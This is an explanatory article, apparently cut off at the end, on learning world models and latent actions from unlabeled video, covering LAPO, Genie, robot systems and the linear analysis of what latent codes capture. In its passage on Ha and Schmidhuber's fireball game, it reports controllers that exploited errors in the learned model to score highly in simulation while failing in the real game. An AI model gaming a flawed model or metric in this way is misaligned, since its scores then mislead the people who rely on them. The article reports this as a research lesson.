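# Learning world models from unlabeled data: how actions, objects and other structure are extracted from state transitions

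## What is a world model, and what is missing from unlabeled data?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change from one moment to the next, usually given an action. A robot with a good world model can compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) begins its history with Craik and reports that researchers still disagree about what a world model is, what it should predict and how to build one. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that researchers apply the term to video predictors, models of compressed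 internal states and even predictive structure inside large robot controllers.

The usual way to train such a model requires recordings of both an agent's actions and what happened next. Most recordings, especially internet videos, show what happened but don't include a record of the actions.

### States, actions and transitions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. The state, s, is the full situation at a moment. An agent seldom has access to all of it and receives an observation instead, for example one video frame. It takes an action a, the state changes to s′, and the agent may receive a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. A transition is the pair of successive states or observations before and after a step. In these terms a world model is, at its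 simplest, a function

s′ = f(s, a).

The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the same function a second output, the predicted reward. It also separates deterministic models, which return a single next state, from stochastic ones, which return probabilities for the possible next states. It warns that deterministic models may make blurred predictions when the future is truly uncertain. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) writes the stochastic version as three distributions: one for the next state given the state and action, one for the observation given the state, and one for the reward. The observation needs its own distribution because a frame rarely shows the full state. A photograph of a rolling ball does not show its speed, for example, so many models also keep a memory of earlier frames.

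### Which labels are missing

To fit f directly, a learner needs triples of state, action and next state. A video file contains successive frames but doesn't record the actions between them. It also lacks object outlines, a list of the objects present, and rewards. Nor does it mark where one act ends and another begins. Opening a door is one recognizable act that takes perhaps fifty frames, but nothing in the file separates those frames from the walk before them. Data can lack all of these labels, and methods differ in which ones they do without.

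The word "unsupervised" hides these differences. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used it for a world model that learned from recordings of two video games, but their predictor received the recorded action at every step. In the car-racing game, it did not receive the reward. In the other game, where the score was survival time, it also learned from a signal that marked the agent's death, which is close to the reward. Similarly, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, trained a network to compress speech recordings from 109 speakers and found that the compressed form kept the words, though the rebuilt speech had different intonation. They used no transcripts or phoneme labels, but they gave the speaker's identity to the part of the network that rebuilt the sound, so the compressed form did not have to include it.

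### The ball and the leaf

Consider a small screen that shows a ball and a leaf. At every step a hidden player moves the ball one column to the left, moves it one column to the right, or leaves it still. The leaf drifts by itself, also by at most one column. Write b for the ball's column, l for the leaf's, a for the player's choice and w for the wind. Then

b′ = b + a and l′ = l + w,

where a and w each equal −1, 0 or +1 and the edges of the screen stop both objects. The leaf's drift is an exogenous change, meaning a change in the observation that the agent's action did not cause. A learner receives thousands of frames, without a or w. What could it recover?

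It could learn a good deal about the motion. The ball's pixels always move together, and so do the leaf's, so it could use enough frames to identify two units that each shift by −1, 0 or +1. It would be harder to tell which one the player controls. If the player is as erratic as the wind, the frames look the same whether the player steers the ball, or steers the leaf while the ball rolls at random. The same frames also fit a player with nine actions who steers both, or no player at all.

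Other gaps matter less, or matter only at certain positions. The learner cannot know that people call −1 "left", but any consistent set of names will work. At the left edge, it cannot tell a push against the edge from no push, because the ball stays put either way. More video of the same kind will not help with this.

Something is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless changes such as renaming. The player's role on this screen is not identifiable from the frames alone. Determining it requires additional information, such as a few transitions with recorded key presses, or an assumption about how players and wind differ.

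A learner can also ignore actions and predict the next frame from the present one. It then estimates an average over the player's habits:

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a),

where π is the player's policy and the sum runs over the possible actions. Suppose the player picks the three options equally often. A network that minimizes squared pixel error will then paint three faint balls side by side, each at a third of full brightness. If the player later takes to moving right, even a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly will go wrong, although the ball still follows the same rule. A model of the form f(s, a) would have stayed correct. *World Model for Robot Learning* accordingly treats models that take the action as an input as the most important kind for control: a robot gains little from a realistic future that does not match what it does.

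### Autoencoders, bottlenecks and codes

Many methods for extracting structure from frames start from an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder turns a frame into a short vector of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from that vector. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt frame resemble the original. The numbers in this vector are latents, variables that the model learns and that nobody has named or measured. Ha and Schmidhuber, for example, compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 latents.

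The squeeze is a bottleneck, a limit on how much information the latents can carry. It prevents the encoder from just copying the frame, so training keeps whatever most reduces the reconstruction error, which may not be what matters to an agent. In the second game that Ha and Schmidhuber used, monsters shoot fireballs at the agent, and the rebuilt frames did not always show the right number of monsters. On the ball-and-leaf screen, latents with a tight bottleneck would be more likely to encode a large leaf than a tiny ball.

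Vector quantization lets us count the limit in bits. Van den Oord and colleagues put a learned list of K vectors, the codebook, between encoder and decoder. The encoder turns an image into a vector z, and the decoder receives the codebook entry eₖ with the smallest distance ‖z − eₖ‖ in place of z. A choice among 512 entries carries at most 9 bits, since 2⁹ = 512. For color images of 128 by 128 pixels, they used a grid of 32 by 32 such choices. This cut the number of bits about 43-fold, and the rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. They also reduced a whole frame from a three-dimensional game environment to three choices, or 27 bits. The rebuilt frames kept much of the room layout and the nearby walls but not the exact pixels.

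Training needs a trick here, because picking the nearest entry is a jump and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, needs slopes. The method copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight back to the encoder's output, as though the lookup had not happened. The quantity to minimize has three parts:

L = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²,

where e is the chosen entry and sg marks a value that the update treats as fixed. The middle term moves the entry toward the encoder's outputs, so that each entry comes to summarize a cluster of them, as the review *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The last term keeps the encoder's output close to the entry chosen for it. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and saw no change in results anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0.

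A small codebook suits actions because there are often only a few of them, and latent action models, which infer actions from pairs of frames, often use one. On the ball-and-leaf screen, three entries can encode either the ball's move or the leaf's move, and nine can encode both. Limiting the number of entries therefore doesn't by itself make the code capture the ball's move rather than the leaf's.

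Latents come without names, so researchers find out what information they hold by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes the latents as input. If a probe can predict the ball's column, the latents contain that information, though the rest of the model may not use it.

### Predicting pixels or predicting features

An autoencoder is trained to reduce errors in pixels, and a world model built the same way predicts the next frame pixel by pixel. Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 that this is the wrong target, because it uses the model's capacity on lighting, texture and other details of appearance. He proposes joint-embedding prediction instead, in which an encoder turns the present frame and the next frame into feature vectors, and a predictor estimates the second vector from the first and, if it was recorded, the action. The training error is the distance between the predicted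 vector and the actual one, so the method needs no decoder. An encoder could bring this error to zero by giving every frame the same vector, which would carry no information, so these methods add a term to the training error or use a training technique that keeps the vectors apart. *LeWorldModel* (2026) is a model of this family that trains from raw pixels.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* takes a middle position. It argues that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but that reconstruction is useful for tracing what a compressed representation has lost, and that only tests can settle how much the loss matters. According to the paper, models that predict observations produce good-looking results and scale with internet video, but they take a lot of compute to run and drift over long predictions. Models that predict latents reduce the compute needed for planning, but they can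 lose critical details and are harder to inspect by eye.

A model that predicts pixels has to account for every flutter of the leaf. A model that predicts features may ignore the leaf because it is hard to predict, but without recorded actions the ball is hard to predict too. If the leaf drifts steadily and the player acts erratically, an objective that favors predictable features could keep the leaf and discard the ball, the one thing the player controls. Whether a model predicts pixels or features, it still needs information about actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats decoding back into images as optional and cautions that a plausible predicted future does not establish that the model follows the action faithfully, or that it helps anyone decide.

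### From 1990 to 2018

Several groups built learned world models around 1990. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* paired two recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. One, the model, predicted the agent's next inputs, including "pain" and "pleasure" inputs, from its present inputs and actions. The other, the controller, improved by following gradients backward through the model. The experiments were small, and pole balancing worked best when a hand-written description of the physics replaced the learned model. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) also used gradients, passing them through a chain of learned models to improve a proposed plan.

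Dyna, a design by Richard Sutton from the same period, uses the model to give the agent extra practice. The agent alternates between real steps and hypothetical steps generated by the model, and applies the same learning rule to both. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it on a 6-by-9-cell maze. With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, the agent generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. Without them, it learned only one more step of the route on each early trip. The agent always received its exact cell as input, so it didn't need to extract its position from images.

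Ha and Schmidhuber applied the approach to pixels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first system to make practice inside a learned latent space work at scale on images, and describes the work as a revival of the 1990 design with new tools. Their agent has three parts. V, an autoencoder, compresses each frame. M, a recurrent network, predicts a probability distribution over the next compressed frame from the current one, the action and its own memory. C, the controller, is a linear formula that turns V's latents and M's memory into an action. For car racing, they recorded 10,000 runs of random driving, trained V on the frames and M on the compressed frames and actions, and then searched for the 867 parameters of C that earned the most reward. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. With V alone it averaged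 632, which suggests that what M had learned about motion contributed substantially to the score.

In the fireball game, C trained entirely inside M's predictions, and some controllers exploited M's errors by finding movements that made fireballs vanish in the simulation but not in the real game. With the randomness of M's predictions turned nearly off, controllers survived 2,086 time steps in simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. More randomness made the simulation harder to exploit, and the best setting gave 918 steps in simulation and 1,092 in the real game, above the 750 required. High scores inside a learned model therefore don't show that the model is useful for training. Dreamer and MuZero, two later families of systems, also act with the help of learned latent models.

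All of these agents acted for themselves, so their actions were on record. Someone who learns from other people's video has no such record.

### Why make actions and objects explicit?

The most practical reason to learn from unlabeled video is its volume. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* assumes that the diversity of training data limits how well a system can generalize in the physical world, and that only the open internet supplies enough diversity. The paper does not test these assumptions, but robot recordings with action labels are scarce. If a learner could extract a consistent code for "left" from unlabeled video, a few labeled transitions would be enough to connect that code to a motor command.

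Explicit actions also help with planning. With three known actions, a planner on the ball-and-leaf screen can check all 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five steps and choose the best. If the model has no explicit action input, the planner has nothing to search over. Explicit objects help with transfer, because a rule about the ball alone still holds when the leaf disappears or a second leaf appears, while a rule about whole frames may fail on a new screen. Explicit structure also makes a model easier to inspect. An engineer can check a statement such as "left moves the ball one column" against the game, but can do much less with 32 unnamed numbers.

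The video lacks the labels that would make this easy. In the Shanghai team's comparison, models with explicit three-dimensional or object structure handle viewpoint and occlusion better than the others, but they need structured supervision and struggle with moving scenes.

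## How can actions be inferred from pairs of frames?

When the ball on the small screen moves from column 4 to column 5, a viewer can guess that the player chose "right". The viewer needs both frames, because three moves are possible from the first. A latent action model infers actions in the same way from every pair of successive frames in a video. It compresses the change between the two frames into a small code, called the latent action, and can be trained without a record of what the player pressed.

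### Two networks and one prediction error

The model consists of two networks. The inverse dynamics model g takes both frames and outputs the latent action. The forward dynamics model f takes the first frame and the latent action and predicts the second frame:

z = g(o, o′) and ô′ = f(o, z).

Training adjusts both networks together to minimize the prediction error

L = ‖o′ − f(o, g(o, o′))‖².

The training data contains no target values for z. The gradient of the error passes through f and z into g, so g learns to output whatever most reduces f's error. Many versions also give both networks some earlier frames, because a single frame cannot show things such as speed.

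For now, we leave out the leaf, ignore the edges of the screen and measure the error in columns. If z carries no information, f's best prediction is that the ball stays put, and the average squared error is 2/3. If z can take two values, the best arrangement uses one for "left" and the other for both "stay" and "right". For the shared value, f predicts a move of half a column to the right, and the average error falls to 1/6. With three values, it falls to zero. So training favors a code that separates the three moves, even without labels.

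The error also falls to zero if the inverse model copies the whole next frame into z and the forward model outputs z and ignores o. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, expected an unrestricted model to do this. Such a latent is useless for control, because choosing one would require knowing the next frame in advance.

A bottleneck is meant to keep g from copying the second frame by limiting the size of its code. On a screen ten columns wide, naming the ball's new column takes ten codes, but naming its move takes only three. Since f already has the first frame, g can save space by encoding only what that frame doesn't determine. Schmidt and Jiang argue that in a deterministic game, the agent's own action is a very compact way to describe this remainder. On the full screen, the first frame doesn't determine the leaf's drift either, and encoding the drift leaves less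 room for the action.

However, limiting the number of codes doesn't determine what each code means. With three codes, g could send the remainder when the ball's new column is divided by 3. A remainder of 0 would then mean a move left to column 3 if the ball was in column 4, but a move right to column 6 if it was in column 5. The forward model knows the old column, so it can decode the move without error. Schmidt and Jiang recognize that one latent may correspond to different actions in different states, and they use a small codebook to push the model toward giving each code the same meaning everywhere. But the remainder code fits in the same codebook, so this works only if the networks learn the simpler rule of one move per code more easily.

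### Three ways to limit the latent

The common bottlenecks are vector quantization, added noise and sparsity.

Vector quantization replaces z with the nearest codebook entry eₖ before it reaches the forward model f, as in van den Oord's autoencoder. With K entries, the code carries at most log₂K bits per transition, or three bits for eight entries. Any differences between transitions that share a code are lost, so f may receive the same code for a short step and a long step to the right. To carry more information, the model can use several codes per transition.

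The noise method keeps z continuous but makes it imprecise. For each dimension d, the inverse model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the forward model receives z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. On its own this would achieve little, because g could make the means huge and the noise negligible. Training therefore adds a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the latent's distribution lies from pure standard noise:

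β · KL = (β/2) Σ_d (μ_d² + σ_d² − 1 − ln σ_d²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the latent then carries no information. For a dimension with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 6.3β. The model will encode information only where doing so reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty, so a larger β leaves less information in the latent.

Sparsity pushes most entries of z to zero. Its main ingredient is the L1 norm ‖z‖₁, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same ordinary length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so the penalty favors the first. A model could also lower the norm by shrinking every latent toward zero. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, prevent this with a floor on length. For a latent with D dimensions, their penalty is

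E(z) = λ₁‖z‖₁ + λ₂ max(√D − ‖z‖₂², 0).

Three added terms are computed over a whole batch of latents. One keeps each dimension's standard deviation from falling much below 1, another discourages dimensions from duplicating each other, and a third acts on the mean. Sparsity is the most complicated method to set up. The coefficient λ₁ controls how much information passes through the latents.

If a method is set too tight, f becomes an ordinary next-frame predictor that ignores actions, and if it is set too loose, f can start copying the next frame.

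### From latent actions to real ones

Once trained, g can label a whole video archive with latent actions, and the labeled video can be used to train two kinds of model. A latent policy learns to predict the agent's next latent action from the current frame, a form of imitation called behavior cloning. A world model learns to predict the next frame from the current frame and the latent action. The forward model is already such a world model, though many teams discard it or train a larger one afterward.

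A policy or world model that uses latent actions can't control a machine yet, because motors don't accept latent codes. A small set of transitions with recorded actions can be used to learn a map between latent and real actions. A policy needs a decoder that maps latent actions to real ones. Planning with a world model requires mapping real actions to latent ones, since the planner proposes real actions and the model accepts only latent ones. If three codes keep the same meaning everywhere, there are 3! = 6 ways to match them to the three moves, and two labeled transitions with different moves are enough to determine which is right. The remainder code's meaning varies by column, so the learner would need labels from several columns and a decoder that also receives the frame.

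As Schmidt and Jiang describe VPT (Baker and colleagues, 2022), it first trains an inverse dynamics model on recordings with real actions, then uses that model to label footage from the web, and finally trains a policy on the result. The inverse model is trained to predict recorded actions, so training doesn't reward it for copying the next frame, and its labels are commands that the agent can execute. But it needs enough labeled recordings to cover what happens in the footage, and the footage has to show an agent with the same controls. Latent action models can learn from video of any agent and need labels only at a later stage, where far fewer may suffice. Behavioral cloning from observation (2018) obtains its labels by letting the agent act in the environment, which Schmidt and Jiang consider inefficient when the agent has trouble reaching the informative situations by itself.

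### ILPO and LAPO

An early method of this kind has no inverse network. Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, proposed ILPO, in which a forward model G makes one prediction for each of a fixed number of latent actions. Only the prediction closest to what actually happened counts toward the loss:

L_min = min over z of ‖Δ − G(s, z)‖², with Δ = s′ − s.

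If the loss corrected all the predictions, each would drift toward the average and produce the three faint balls again. Correcting only the closest one lets each latent action specialize in one type of transition. At the same time, ILPO learns a latent policy π(z | s) by adjusting the weights of these predictions until their weighted average matches the observed next state. The agent then takes some steps of its own. After each one, it finds the latent action whose prediction best fits the result and labels it with the real action it just took.

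Edwards and colleagues tested this on three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, and on the platform game CoinRun. They report that the agent matched the expert after a few steps of interaction and did better than behavioral cloning from observation. The designer has to choose the number of latent actions, and the number of real actions is only a first guess. For example, an agent that tries to move right when a wall blocks it stays where it is, and this may look like a separate action.

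ILPO's policy loss also constrains very little. If the three predicted movements are −1, 0 and +1 column, an average of zero fits a player who always stays still as well as one who goes left and right equally often. Schmidt and Jiang criticize the loss on related grounds and report that ILPO often settles on a few latent actions and never uses the rest. In their tests, its policy collapsed in several games of Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They reproduced the good CoinRun results, but those came from single levels.

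Their own method, LAPO, uses the full pair of networks with vector quantization. They recorded about 8 million frames from expert agents in the Procgen games and withheld the actions. After training a separate model for each game, they plotted the latents in two dimensions and colored each point by the true action. In games such as Maze and Miner, the points formed clear clusters that matched the true actions. In CoinRun, Jumper and some others, the clusters were more fragmented. These games show only the part of the level around the player, so each movement reveals new scenery, which the latent must include for f to predict the frame. Some actions also had several clusters. In BigFish, each true action had four, probably because the same action has different effects in different places.

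The clusters were good enough for control. With a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labeled transitions, the latent policy played as well as an agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. More labels helped only up to a point. Schmidt and Jiang suspect this was because the decoder received the latent action but not the frame, so it could not handle a code whose meaning depends on the situation. When they instead let the agent practice in the game with rewards for 4 million frames, it reached the expert's level on average and exceeded it in 9 of the 16 games. PPO from scratch reached 44 percent of the expert's level with the same amount of practice. Results were worse without vector quantization. The conditions were favorable because the videos showed a skilled agent playing the same game, with the same body and camera as the learner.

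### Genie and playable video

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) applied latent actions to internet video on a much larger scale. They filtered over 200,000 hours of gaming videos down to 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, at low resolution and ten frames per second. The system has three parts and about 11 billion parameters in total. A tokenizer compresses frames into discrete codes, a latent action model infers one of eight latent actions for each transition, and a large dynamics model predicts the codes of the next frame from the earlier frames and the latent actions. The latent action model works directly on pixels and has its own small forward model, which is used only to provide a training signal.

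The inverse model is no longer needed during play. The player supplies a starting image and chooses a number from 0 to 7, the system looks up the matching codebook entry, and the dynamics model generates the next frame. Bruce and colleagues kept the codebook small partly so that people could play. A new player doesn't know what each number does, but the researchers found that each number's effect stayed the same across different images, and they compare learning these effects to learning the buttons on a new controller. The model also responded to hand-drawn sketches and photographs, which look nothing like its training videos.

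To measure how much the latent actions control the generated video, Bruce and colleagues generated each clip twice, once with the latent actions inferred from the real video and once with random ones, and compared how closely each version matched the real frames. A large gap shows that the latent actions change what happens on the screen, but not that they correspond to the original players' button presses, which nobody recorded.

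The later Genie models moved to three dimensions. According to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), Genie 3 generates playable environments in real time at 24 frames per second. *Matrix-Game 4.0* itself uses ordinary game code, rather than a learned model, to compute what happens, and uses a network only to render the images.

### Robots

LAPA (Latent Action Pretraining, by Ye and colleagues, 2024) brought the method to robots. It extracts quantized latent actions from video and trains a vision-language-action model to predict them. Such a model turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. LAPA then uses labeled robot data to adapt the model to real commands. The latent actions serve as pretraining targets for a policy, and systems of this type often discard the forward model.

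Routray, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ViPRA*, argue that this wastes what video can teach about how scenes change. Their model predicts both a future frame and the sequence of latent actions leading to it. It learned from 198,000 human videos and about the same number of robot videos without action labels. Each latent action is made up of several entries from a codebook of eight. The inverse model receives the whole clip instead of one pair of frames, which helps it distinguish picking up an object from putting it down. An additional loss compares optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel, in the predicted and real videos. The system learned the final mapping to motor commands from 100 to 200 demonstrations by a human operator. It then scored 16 percent higher than the strongest earlier methods on a simulated benchmark and 13 percent higher on real robots.

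A 2026 system from the robotics company Robbyant drops the codebook and relies on a latent with few dimensions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, have the forward model turn each latent action ℓ into two quantities, K and δ, and predict the next frame's features as

ẑ′ = Kz + δ,

where z now stands for the features of the present frame. K moves information from one part of the image to another, and δ adds whatever movement alone cannot explain. A second network has to recover the earlier frame from the later one and the same latent action. Zhang and colleagues report that the robot learns new tasks from 10 to 15 demonstrations, but this is the developer's own figure for a large system in which latent actions are one part.

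The survey *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) places latent-action methods between policies that learn from video without a separate action code and systems that predict something a person can check, such as the path of the robot's hand. According to the survey, latent actions reduce the need for labeled robot data, but the codes may mix the agent's actions with changes the agent didn't cause, and the mapping from codes to real commands can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

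### Latent actions from ordinary video

Ordinary video contains a wider range of actions than platform games or tabletop robotics. People dance, cars drive into view and the camera moves, and the clips share no single body or controller. In January 2026, Garrido and colleagues trained inverse and forward models on such video, using 16-frame clips at four frames per second from YoutubeTemporal-1B, a very large collection of YouTube videos. A frozen copy of V-JEPA 2, a video network trained by joint-embedding prediction, turned the frames into features. Both models worked only with these features, and each latent action had 128 dimensions. A separate decoder turned the predictions into images so that the researchers could inspect them.

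They compared the three bottlenecks at several strengths. They measured capacity by how well each model predicted ordinary video when the inverse model saw the next frame and supplied the latent action. Adjusting the noise or sparsity produced latents ranging from nearly unrestricted to nearly useless. The quantized models' prediction accuracy stayed close to that of a model with no latent actions. In a clip of a man walking into a room, the best noisy and sparse models showed him entering and moving, while the quantized model produced a vague blob. Even the good predictions lost the exact color of his shirt, which suggests that the latent encoded the event more than the exact pixels.

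This is evidence against the usual form of quantization for varied video. It may not count against discrete codes in general, because Garrido and colleagues tested only one scheme, taken from an earlier robot system, and a code with more choices per transition would carry more information. The training videos also mattered. When they trained a model only on DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and gave it a clip of a person entering a room, it generated a robot arm instead of a person.

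A good latent action should also work in videos other than the one it came from. To test this, the researchers inferred latent actions from video A and applied them to an unrelated video B. They then inferred the actions again from the generated version of B and applied those to A. If the actions transfer well, the prediction for A should be almost as good as with the actions inferred directly from A. They measured errors with LPIPS, a distance between images that tracks perceived similarity better than pixel differences do (lower is better). The table gives their results for Kinetics, a dataset of human activity videos, with the planning results on DROID in the last column.

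| Bottleneck | Capacity | LPIPS with original actions | LPIPS after round trip | Planning error on DROID (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Low | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Sparsity | High | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Noise | Low | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Noise | High | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Quantization | Low | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Quantization | High | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The quantized latents lost the least accuracy in the round trip, but this is weak evidence in their favor, because a model that ignored its latent actions would make the same prediction with any latent and so lose nothing. The high-capacity sparse and noisy models lost more accuracy but still finished with lower errors than the quantized ones. Copying the next frame could also make transfer look good, so Garrido and colleagues checked for it separately and found no sign that the models relied on it.

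When Garrido and colleagues applied the latent actions of a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left. When they applied a walking motion to a scene with two people, only the person closest to the walker's position in the original video began to move. The latent action seems to encode roughly "whatever is at this place in the image moves left". The researchers attribute this to the variety of the videos, which have no common body and so share only the camera's frame as a reference.

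This makes the latents flexible, but it complicates their use on a robot, because the same arm movement looks different from different camera positions. The researchers trained a small network, called a controller, to convert recorded robot actions into latent ones. When the controller received only the robot action, the predicted arm stayed still, but the controller worked once it also received the features of the preceding frame. The ball-and-leaf remainder code has the same weakness, since its meaning also depends on where things are.

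With the controller, a planner could use the world model to find actions leading from a starting image to a goal image, both taken from recordings of a real robot arm. The planner sampled 300 sequences of three actions, used the model to predict where each would lead, and kept the ten whose predicted features were closest to the goal's. It then sampled new sequences around those ten, and repeated this for 15 rounds. The planning error is the distance between the total planned movement and the movement in the recording, averaged over 64 trials. The best noisy model had an error of 0.10 meters, compared with 0.15 for V-JEPA 2-AC, a similar model trained with known robot actions. The best model with known actions reached 0.05. The test compared plans with recordings, so it doesn't show how often a robot following these plans would complete a task.

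The results were similar for navigation. On RECON, a set of recordings from a moving robot's camera, the best latent action model had a relative position error of 0.40. That was better than NoMaD, a navigation policy, at 0.52, but worse than a world model trained on recorded actions, at 0.35.

The models with the best predictions didn't always produce the best plans. On DROID, the noisy model with medium capacity gave the best predictions through the controller, but the high-capacity one planned slightly better. Longer training clearly improved planning, while more video had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that these tests mostly involve simple movements, so capturing richer actions does little to improve the results. Adding robot video without its action labels to the training data helped much more. The best such model reached an error of 0.06, almost the same as the best model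 with labels. For controlling a particular robot, unlabeled video of that robot may therefore help more than a larger amount of other video.

### Time series

The same algorithm can run on data without an agent. *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two frames with two stretches of measurements, such as weather readings or web traffic. For forecasting, the first stretch has 320 time steps and the second has the next 48. An inverse model compresses the change between them into two choices from a codebook of 16 entries, which allows 256 latent actions. A forward model reconstructs the second stretch from the first and the latent action. A separate world model then learns to predict features of the second stretch.

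At test time the second stretch is unknown, so a latent policy must predict the action from the first. With the paper's own encoder, forecasts from the predicted features had a lower squared error than those from the encoder's original features in all 11 settings. On one benchmark with several variables, the error fell from 1.218 to 0.678. Classification results were mixed, with predicted features alone giving gains on 11 of 16 datasets. Replacing the latent actions with random ones made the results worse, so the world model does use them.

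It is less clear what the latent actions contribute. The policy computes its guess from the first stretch and a tag for the task, so the guess cannot add information about the future. Any gain must come from putting the available information in a more useful form or from the additional training. Comparison with an equally large predictor trained without latent actions would help separate these explanations. "Action" is also a loose term for this kind of data, because a code may summarize something nobody chose, such as a change in the weather.

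## When do inferred actions match the real ones?

A latent action model encodes whatever best helps it predict the next frame. In a game with a still background, that is usually the player's move. But most video also contains exogenous changes, such as passers-by, camera shake and swaying trees, and the training error includes these in the same way as changes caused by the agent. On the ball-and-leaf screen, a small latent may be able to encode only one of the two movements, and nothing so far ensures that it will be the ball's.

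### The largest change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, replaced the neural networks of a latent action model with linear maps so that they could work out exactly what training produces. They treat each observation as a vector and assume that changes add up:

o′ = o + q + e,

where q is the controllable change, which the agent's action causes, and e is the exogenous change. The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training adjusts the four matrices A, B, C and D. The only bottleneck is that z has fewer dimensions than the observation.

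Substituting the first equation into the other two gives the prediction error

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + e),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose that the changes are uncorrelated with the present observation. Then the two terms contribute separately to the average squared error, and training can remove the first one entirely by setting A = I − BC − BD. What remains is

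L = E‖(BD − I)(q + e)‖²,

where E stands for the average over the data. D squeezes the total change q + e into a few numbers, and B expands them again. Minimizing the loss amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds the directions in which data vary most. A latent with d dimensions keeps the d directions in which q + e varies most, and the remaining loss is the sum of the variances in the other directions. The loss contains q and e only as a sum, so training has no reason to prefer q.

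On the small screen, two numbers describe each frame: the ball's column and the leaf's column. Suppose the player always moves the ball one column left or right at random, while gusts move the leaf two columns either way. The ball's moves have variance 1 and the leaf's have variance 4. If a one-dimensional latent encodes the ball, it misses the leaf's movement and the loss is 4. Encoding the leaf instead gives a loss of 1, and an equal mix of the two gives 2.5. So the model encodes the leaf, and a policy trained on its latents would learn to imitate the gusts instead of the player.

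A two-dimensional latent can encode both the player's move and the ball's, which brings the loss to zero. However, any reversible mixture of the two numbers gives the same loss, so the latent need not store the two moves separately. Finding the player's action still requires labels. In a model that predicts pixels, the variances also depend on how large and bright the objects are.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 128-dimensional observations and eight-dimensional actions. When the actions caused all of the change, latents with eight or more dimensions captured the actions completely without any labels. Noise of equal strength in every direction, which roughly describes sensor noise, did little harm. It raises the variance in every direction by the same amount, so the ranking of directions by variance stays the same.

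Changes caused by other agents were more harmful. When their standard deviation was half that of the controllable change, the latent captured the actions first, and eight dimensions remained the best size. When it was twice as large, the same ratio as on the screen above, the latent captured the other agents first, so no size captured the actions and excluded everything else. The researchers suggest removing clips with strong disturbances, such as heavy camera shake, before training.

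### Predictable players and shifting codes

The PCA result assumes that the player's choices don't depend on what is on the screen. Skilled players usually do respond to what they see. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the action into a part that follows a fixed rule and a random part:

a = Πo + r,

where the matrix Π is the rule and r is random. The forward model receives o, so it can learn the rule and predict its effects without help. The latent needs to carry only the effect of r. If the player always steers the ball toward the center, for example, the present frame already reveals the next move, and the latent is free to encode the leaf.

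In the simulations, the latents contained less information about the action as the policy became more predictable. Zhang and colleagues conclude that expert recordings may not be enough and recommend adding more exploratory ones. A clear action code requires players who sometimes do something unexpected, which conflicts with the need for skilled players when the goal is to imitate the people in the videos.

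The linear model has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the leaf. The latent can include any multiple of the present observation, because A can subtract it again:

Bz = (q + e) + αo and A = (1 − α)I

give the same prediction for every α. As a result, the meaning of a latent can depend on where things are, as in the remainder code, where each code's meaning varied with the ball's column.

Random shifts can prevent this. The robot system IGOR (Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies one random crop to both of the inverse model's input frames and another to the forward model's input and target. On the small screen, we could shift the inverse model's frames by one random number of columns and the forward model's frames by another. The remainder code then stops working, because the forward model's input no longer determines the column in the inverse model's frames, but a code for the move itself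 still works.

Zhang and colleagues prove the linear version of this. With random shifts, training leads to A = I and C = −D, so the latent z = D(o′ − o) depends only on the change. In their simulations, shifts with just a tenth of the observations' variance improved the latents a great deal. But o′ − o still includes the leaf's movement, so random shifts don't separate the changes the agent caused from the others.

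### Distracting backgrounds

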